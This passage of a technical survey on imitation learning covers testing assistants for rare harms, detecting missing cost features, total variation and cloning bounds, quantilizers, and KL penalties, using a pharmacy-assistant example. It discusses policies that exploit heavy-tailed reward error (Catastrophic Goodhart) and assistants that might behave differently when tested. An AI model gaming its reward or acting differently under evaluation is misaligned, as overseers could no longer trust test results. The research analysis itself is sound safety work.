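- The test orders must be independent and resemble the orders the assistant will handle later. In the scanner example, one log-off affects the rest of the shift, so the manager would have to count shifts instead of orders.
- The assistant must not change after the test, and it must behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
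- The harm must be rare enough for a good assistant to pass. If the pharmacist herself left 2% of orders high-risk and unchecked, a perfect copy of her would almost certainly fail.

The test also requires running an assistant that may be dangerous. But a pharmacist can review each order before it goes out, and a very bad assistant would fail the test within a few orders.

When a dangerous circumstance is very rare, it helps to choose the test orders deliberately. In the allergy example, one order in 10,000 is for an allergic patient, and dispensing it causes a harm of 10,000. To show that the average harm is below 0.1 per order, the manager would need about 300,000 random orders with no harm. The manager could instead test 29 orders for allergic patients. If none caused harm, that would show that the assistant makes this mistake with fewer than 10% of such orders, which gives the same limit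 on average harm. This only works if the manager already knows which patients are at risk and how often they come in.

Each count covers only one named harm, whereas matching features covers every cost in their span. Counting more harms requires few additional orders, since the same orders can be checked for all of them. About 9,900 orders without any of 1,000 named harms would give 95% confidence that all their rates are below one in a thousand.

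### When demonstrations reveal a missing feature

All these methods require someone to name the harm, but demonstrations sometimes indicate that the class lacks a feature even when nobody knows which one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) looks for demonstrations that no cost in the class explains well. It uses the maximum entropy model with cost weights β·θ, where θ has length 1 and β measures how closely the person seems to follow the cost with weights θ. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at large β they choose almost perfectly.

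Most methods choose β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ. If the most likely β is low for every θ, no cost in the class explains the demonstration, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

In one example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table, and its features are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a person guided the arm to keep the cup near the table, the method found the right weights with a fairly high β, even though the movement was imperfect. A computer-generated demonstration then kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The method found no clear weights, and the lowest values of β were the most likely.

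The pharmacist's demonstrations would also produce this sign. With the two original features, the maximum entropy model represents her rule as a coin toss, so the best estimate of β is zero, as it would be for a pharmacist who really did toss a coin. To tell the two pharmacists apart, someone has to look at the orders and notice that the first one double-checks all the high-risk orders and none of the others.

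Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might ignore corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task. That would be a poor response if the person is trying to prevent harm, because an unexplained correction may be the only evidence that the robot's model is missing a feature.

The sign can also fail to appear. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may fit a demonstration fairly well with the wrong cost and treat the rest as noise, especially if its class is rich. Suppose half of all orders are high-risk, and the pharmacist double-checks all of those and 80% of the low-risk ones. She then double-checks 90% of orders overall, which the model can fit as a strong preference for double-checks with occasional lapses. An assistant trained on that fit would skip the double-check on 10% of high-risk orders too, or 5% of all orders.

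More varied recordings would show that something is wrong, whereas with more recordings of the same kind the estimate would settle at 90%. On a day with only high-risk orders, the pharmacist would double-check all of them, and on a day with only low-risk orders she would double-check 80%, so no single weight on "double-checked" fits both days. Bobu and colleagues similarly expect that with enough varied input, no cost in the class will explain all of it.

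The sign is also faint when only a small part of the reward is missing. Haug and colleagues prove that for some reward the learner can express, the best policy falls short of looking optimal by at most

D · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the teaching risk, D is the largest distance between two policies' feature vectors, and ‖A‖ is the most by which the learner's view stretches any vector. If D and ‖A‖ are both 1, a teaching risk of 0.1 makes the teacher look at most about 0.1 worse than optimal, which would be easy to mistake for a few careless decisions.

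Recordings also contain no information about situations that never came up. In the allergy example, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 recorded orders include no allergic patient.

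## Guarantees that cover every bounded cost

Adding a feature or counting harmful events requires someone to name the harm. When nobody can, a guarantee has to cover every cost at once. Some guarantees do, and their only assumption about the cost is a limit on its size. They also assume that the policies available to the learner include the demonstrator's policy, or one close to it.

### Total variation distance

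The total variation distance between imitator and demonstrator is half the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures:

TV = ½ · Σ |ρ_I(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)|, over all pairs (s, a).

The total variation distance is 0 when the two measures are identical and 1 when the two policies have no state-action pair in common. It is also the class distance for the class of all functions with values between 0 and 1. The function in that class that best separates the policies is 1 on state-action pairs that the imitator visits more often than the demonstrator does, and 0 elsewhere.

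Any bounded cost fits into this class after subtracting its smallest value and dividing by its range, which is its largest value minus its smallest. For every cost, therefore,

imitator's expected cost − demonstrator's expected cost ≤ range of the cost × TV.

The reversed pharmacy assistant is at distance 1 from the pharmacist, so this measure detects it. An assistant that copies her but skips 1% of the high-risk checks is at distance 0.005. The share of orders that are high-risk and unchecked rises by exactly 0.005, and no other cost between 0 and 1 can rise by more than that per order.

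The same bound holds for whole runs if we replace the occupancy measure with the probability of each complete run, and the cost per step with the run's total cost. In the scanner example, an imitator that logs off after the first order with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the pharmacist is at distance 0.1, so any cost between 0 and 100 per shift can rise by at most 10. Unchecked high-risk orders actually rise by 4.95. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that the bound is exact when the state records everything so far, as in text generation. The worst excess over all costs with totals between 0 and 1 then equals the distance, so no smaller number could cover every such cost.

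When there are very many states, this distance cannot be measured from samples alone, as with the unlimited discriminators that Sun and colleagues considered. The bound must instead come from an assumption about policies.

### Behavioural cloning and the squared horizon

Behavioural cloning trains the imitator to predict the demonstrator's actions, without using a cost or a discriminator. The imitator assigns a probability to every action in each recorded state, and training minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. A recorded action adds 0.11 to the loss if its assigned probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. With unlimited data, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the imitator's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

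Xu and colleagues prove that if this average divergence is at most ε, then

demonstrator's total reward − imitator's total reward ≤ 2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1−γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. Three steps explain the form of the bound:

1. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two action distributions is at most √(KL/2). Averaged over the demonstrator's states, it is at most √(ε/2).
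2. A different action can lead to different states for the rest of the run. This can make the distance between the occupancy measures up to 1/(1−γ) times as large.
3. Multiplying by the range, 2R_max, gives the largest gap per step, and a second factor of 1/(1−γ) turns it into a total.

These steps give half the constant in the theorem but the same horizon factor, which affects the bound far more. Subtracting ½ from a harm between 0 and 1 gives R_max = ½. With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, the theorem bounds the extra harm at 1.4, and the total harm cannot exceed 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 141, although the total cannot exceed 100. Lowering that bound to 1 would require ε to be five billionths.

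Xu and colleagues show that the squared horizon is unavoidable in the worst case, using an example much like logging off the scanner.

### When the horizon factor disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a better bound by measuring the error over whole runs. Minimising the log loss over steps also finds the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood then apply to the distribution of runs, provided that the demonstrator's policy is in the policy class Π. With n recorded runs and probability at least 1−δ,

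squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs, where P and Q are a run's probabilities under the two policies. The total variation distance is never larger than its square root. When the demonstrator never acts at random, Foster and colleagues show that the loss in total reward is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the range of a run's total reward. The number of steps H does not appear.

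The proof considers the probability that the imitator and demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so this probability is the same whether one follows the demonstrator or the imitator. The older analysis bounds the average error per step on the demonstrator's states, then multiplies by H to allow for what happens after a mistake.

The bound can still depend on H through R or through the size of the policy class. If each step can cost up to 1, then R equals H. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. The table shows how the bound grows in each case. In the table, Π₁ is the set of policies available at a single step.

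| | Total cost stays within a fixed range R | Each step can cost up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps | R · log\|Π\| / n | H · log\|Π\| / n |
| A separate policy for each step | H · R · log\|Π₁\| / n | H² · log\|Π₁\| / n |

In the scanner example, suppose the assistant follows one fixed rule all day. The rule determines, for each level of risk, whether to double-check and whether to log off afterwards, so there are 16 possible rules. For shifts of 100 orders, the theorem requires about 5,200 recorded shifts to keep the extra harm below 1 per shift with 95% confidence. If the assistant can use a different rule for each order, the requirement rises to about 225,000 shifts. Doubling the shift length doubles the requirement for a fixed rule and roughly quadruples it for rules that can change. The theorem has to hold for every class of the same size, so it requires thousands of shifts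 even for a fixed rule simple enough that a single shift would normally reveal it.

This is consistent with the squared horizon in Xu and colleagues' theorem, because that theorem starts from the average error per step. The KL divergence for a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step, so an average of 0.0001 per step comes to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. Anyone with a per-step loss from a training log therefore has to multiply it by the length of the run before using one of the newer bounds.

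Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They rescaled the total reward to the same range for every run length, and the clone's shortfall stayed the same or fell slightly as runs got longer. Their results for text generation were less clear.

Demonstrators who act partly at random are harder to copy, because the error in general shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Halving it therefore takes four times as many runs. If each step can also cost up to 1, the number of runs needed can grow with H², the square of the number of steps, even when the same policy is used at every step.

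### When the demonstrator is outside the policy class

These theorems require no assumption about the harm, but they require the demonstrator's policy to be in the class. The pharmacist's policy is outside the class in the earlier example, where the assistant cannot see an order's risk and double-checks every order with the same probability p. The assistant's total variation distance from the pharmacist is 0.5 for every p. Minimizing log loss gives p = ½, the pharmacist's overall rate, which leaves 25% of all orders high-risk and unchecked. Checking every order would give the same distance and cause no harm.

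A much smaller mismatch can be just as harmful. Suppose the pharmacist forgets a high-risk check once in 10,000 orders, and the class contains only her intended rule, which never lapses, and a policy that tosses a coin for every order. The intended rule is at distance 0.0001 from her, and the coin toss is at about 0.5. But the intended rule gives a lapse a probability of zero, so one lapse in the recordings makes its log loss infinite, and training selects the coin toss.

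Rohatgi and colleagues study how much worse the clone can be than the best policy in the class. Let W be the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and a candidate policy's. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, the clone's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is at most of order

(H · log W / δ) × the best policy's squared distance.

For H = 100, W = 10 and δ = 0.05, the factor is about 4,600, ignoring the theorem's constant. The best policy would therefore have to be within about 0.0002 of the expert for the bound to be informative. In the forgetful pharmacist example, W is infinite.

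If the demonstrator is a model that reports its own probabilities, mixing a small share of them into each candidate's probabilities during training removes the infinite loss. In the pharmacy, mixing in 1% of the pharmacist's probabilities is enough for her rule to beat the coin toss easily. Rohatgi and colleagues also describe a method that compares candidates in pairs over whole runs. Its factor does not grow with H, but it has to solve a minimax problem over all policies, which is impractical for large classes. They prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each step has a factor of order H in the worst case. Their proof uses an example in which the best policy's error is only 2⁻ᴴ, so it does not show what happens with the larger errors that would worry a designer.

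*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if the demonstrator's policy is outside the learner's policy class, the learner cannot get better statistical guarantees even by asking for the demonstrator's long-run value of any action in any state. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures the mismatch as the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the demonstrator's at least once during a run. If that policy departs in 1% of shifts, any cost between 0 and 100 per shift can rise by at most 1 on average. This bound applies to the best policy in the class, and training may find a different one.

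In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) prove that cloning can fail even when a whole response is treated as one action, so that errors cannot build up over steps. It can fail because the demonstrator rarely gives the kind of answer that the student could learn. If an expert solves 99% of problems by a method too complex for the student, only 1% of the recordings contain anything the student can reproduce.

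In the experiments, a language model cloned a demonstrator trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning, so the demonstrator was in the student's policy class. The student matched the demonstrator's performance on number puzzles and mathematics problems, and feedback on the student's own answers brought no further improvement. When the student cloned the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on school mathematics, it fell well short of that model. These results support the theory, but the two demonstrators also differed in how far they were from the student at the start.

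Zhang, Gai and colleagues show that feedback from the demonstrator on the student's own answers can overcome the mismatch, provided that the demonstrator's preferences agree with the true reward or differ from it only in ways the student cannot reproduce. Because this condition concerns one particular reward, it does not protect against harms which that reward leaves out. Avoiding the assumption about policies therefore brings back an assumption about costs.

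### Matching the reward without copying the demonstrator

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, make that exchange deliberately. They consider questions with many acceptable answers and assume that the true reward belongs to a known, finite class, while the demonstrator's policy can be anything.

It can be impossible to copy an expert even when matching her reward is trivial. Suppose two equivalent brands are both correct for every patient, and the pharmacist always picks the same one for a given patient. For any number m of orders the designer records, consider a pharmacy with 2m patients, all equally likely to come in. At least half of them never appear in the recordings. If a fair coin toss determined the pharmacist's choice for each patient, an imitator's distance from her averages at least ½ on those patients, and so at least ¼ overall.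 But both brands are correct, so the assistant matches her reward without seeing any orders.

Minimizing log loss can also produce an imitator that fails at the task itself. In another of their constructions, one question has two possible lists of correct answers, one with 100 answers and the other with 101. Only one answer is on both lists, and the demonstrator always gives it. The learner chooses between two policies, each of which picks uniformly at random from one list. The shared answer has probability 1/100 under the policy for the shorter list and 1/101 under the other, so minimizing log loss always selects the policy for the shorter list. If the longer list is the true one, the imitator answers correctly only 1% of the time, even with unlimited data.

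Their own method keeps a weight for every reward function in the class. With demonstrations that are always correct, it works as follows:

1. Give every function a weight of 1.
2. For each question, give the answer that the largest total weight of functions counts as correct.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer. Set the weight of every function that counts it as wrong to zero. Double the weight of every function that counts it as right but the learner's answer as wrong.

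With the two lists, the method gives the shared answer at once, because both functions count it as correct. In general, the total weight never rises, because the functions that count the learner's answer as correct have at least as much weight as those that count the demonstrator's as correct. Each mistake doubles the true reward function's weight, and that weight cannot exceed the starting total. A class of a million functions therefore allows at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells the learner which answers were mistakes.

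Joshi and colleagues stress that the method works by doing well on every reward function in the class at once. The guarantee covers only those functions. Suppose one of the two brands contains lactose, and the pharmacist's choices partly reflect which patients cannot tolerate it. If every function in the class counts both brands as correct, the assistant may give those patients the brand with lactose. A reader therefore has to check again whether any function in the class penalizes the harm.

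One of their results covers some unnamed harms. From a finite class of policies, a designer can build a reward class of at most the same size, in which each function gives 1 to any answer that a particular policy might give and 0 to all others. If the demonstrator's policy is in the original class, the learner gives only answers that the demonstrator might have given, except with a small probability ε. For any harm scored from 0 to 1 that the demonstrator never causes, the learner's expected harm is then at most ε, whether or not anyone has thought of that harm. With a million policies, about 27,000 demonstrations bring ε to 0.01 with 95% confidence.

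### Large harms and probability ratios

An ε of 0.01 is reassuring when the harm is at most 1. Suppose instead that a fatal mix-up counts as 1,000 units of harm and the pharmacist makes one in every million orders, so her expected harm is 0.001 per order. An imitator at total variation distance 0.01 from her could make the mix-up in 1% of orders, raising the expected harm by as much as 10 per order, ten thousand times her level.

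A limit on the ratio of probabilities does much better. If the imitator reaches no state-action pair more than B times as often as the demonstrator, then for every cost that is never negative,

imitator's expected cost ≤ B × demonstrator's expected cost.

This follows from replacing each ρ_I(s, a) in the imitator's expected cost with B·ρ_E(s, a), which is at least as large. The same factor B applies to harms of any size, so at B = 2, an expected harm of 0.001 under the expert becomes at most 0.002 under the imitator.

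For ordinary costs, the same ratio is a weak guarantee. It allows a total variation distance of up to ½, and a cost of 0.3 per order may double to 0.6. It also rules out any action that the demonstrator has no chance of taking. If the pharmacist always follows her rule, the only policy with a finite ratio is her own.

Joshi and colleagues use a lemma from Foster and colleagues that combines a ratio with a distance. For any harm between 0 and R,

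imitator's expected harm ≤ 2 × demonstrator's expected harm + R × squared Hellinger distance.

With a squared distance of one in a million, the fatal mix-up can cause at most 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003 units of harm per order. The total variation distance could be as large as 0.001, so a bound based on it would allow an excess of 1 unit. But guaranteeing such a small squared distance by cloning takes about 34 million independent orders if the class has a million policies.

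### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a way to improve on a demonstrator while keeping the ratio limited by design. A quantilizer chooses an action in three steps:

1. Start from a base distribution over actions, such as the demonstrator's.
2. Rank the actions by the score that the designer wants to raise.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the base distribution, and draw one of them in proportion to its base probability.

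Each remaining action has 1/q times its base probability, so the expected value of every nonnegative cost rises by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose the fatal mix-up saves time and gets the highest score. A system that always picks the highest score would cause 1,000 units of harm on every order. A quantilizer with q = ½ makes the mix-up twice in a million orders, for an expected harm of 0.002. With q = 0.001, it chooses among better-scoring actions, but the expected harm can rise to 1.

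The factor applies to each decision, so a ratio of 2 at each of 100 steps can multiply to 2¹⁰⁰ over a run. A useful limit therefore has to apply to whole runs. The harm also depends on the base distribution. A clone at total variation distance 0.01 from the pharmacist may already cause about 10 units of harm per order, and a quantilizer with q = ½ that uses this clone as its base could double that to 20.

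### What a ratio costs to certify

Testing a finished imitator for a ratio takes a lot of data, even for one named event. Suppose the manager knows that the pharmacist makes the fatal mix-up once in a million orders and wants to rule out an assistant that makes it twice as often. A suitable test runs the assistant on 10 million orders and accepts it if there are at most 12 mix-ups. An assistant with twice the pharmacist's rate passes about 4% of the time, but even a perfect copy of her fails about 21% of the time. For an unnamed harm, the ratio would have to hold for every event, and no count of outcomes can establish that.

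It is easier when both policies are models that report their probabilities. Someone can draw responses from the imitator and compute the ratio for each one. If none of 3,000 responses has a ratio above 2, then with 95% confidence fewer than one response in a thousand does. For a harm between 0 and R, this gives

imitator's expected harm ≤ 2 × demonstrator's expected harm + R/1,000.

For the fatal mix-up, the last term is 1 unit per response, which is still a thousand times the pharmacist's level. Most of the bound comes from the small share of responses that the sample may have missed.

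The test is unnecessary if the system limits the ratio by design. If the system draws two responses from the demonstrator model and returns the better-scoring one, no response can be more than twice as likely as under the demonstrator, because each had only two chances to appear. With N draws, the ratio is at most N. But the system then has to run the demonstrator model N times for every answer, and the reason for training an imitator was that it needs less compute. If the demonstrator is a person, that person would have to write N responses for every answer, and the imitator would not be used at all.

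### KL penalties and heavy tails

A KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits only the average logarithm of the probability ratio, which can be small even when some ratios are very large. Suppose an assistant makes the fatal mix-up in 1% of orders and otherwise behaves like the pharmacist. Its probability ratio for the mix-up is 10,000, but its KL divergence from the pharmacist's policy is only about 0.08.

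*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, examines what this means for a policy that maximises an imperfect reward, modelled as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than those of an exponential distribution, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but with no more true utility than it has.

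For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the starting policy. A new policy moves a thousandth of its probability to outcomes with an error above a million. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.02, but its average error rises by about 2,000. If the error followed a standard normal distribution instead, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2. The same calculation applies to a harm with a heavy tail.

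Kwa et al. also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. The result is therefore more a warning about rewards from other sources than a description of the models they tested.

Limiting the reward removes the problem. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty of weight β implies that no probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 1.44 this factor is 2, the same as for a quantilizer with q = ½. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and the fatal mix-up could then cause 22 units of harm per order.
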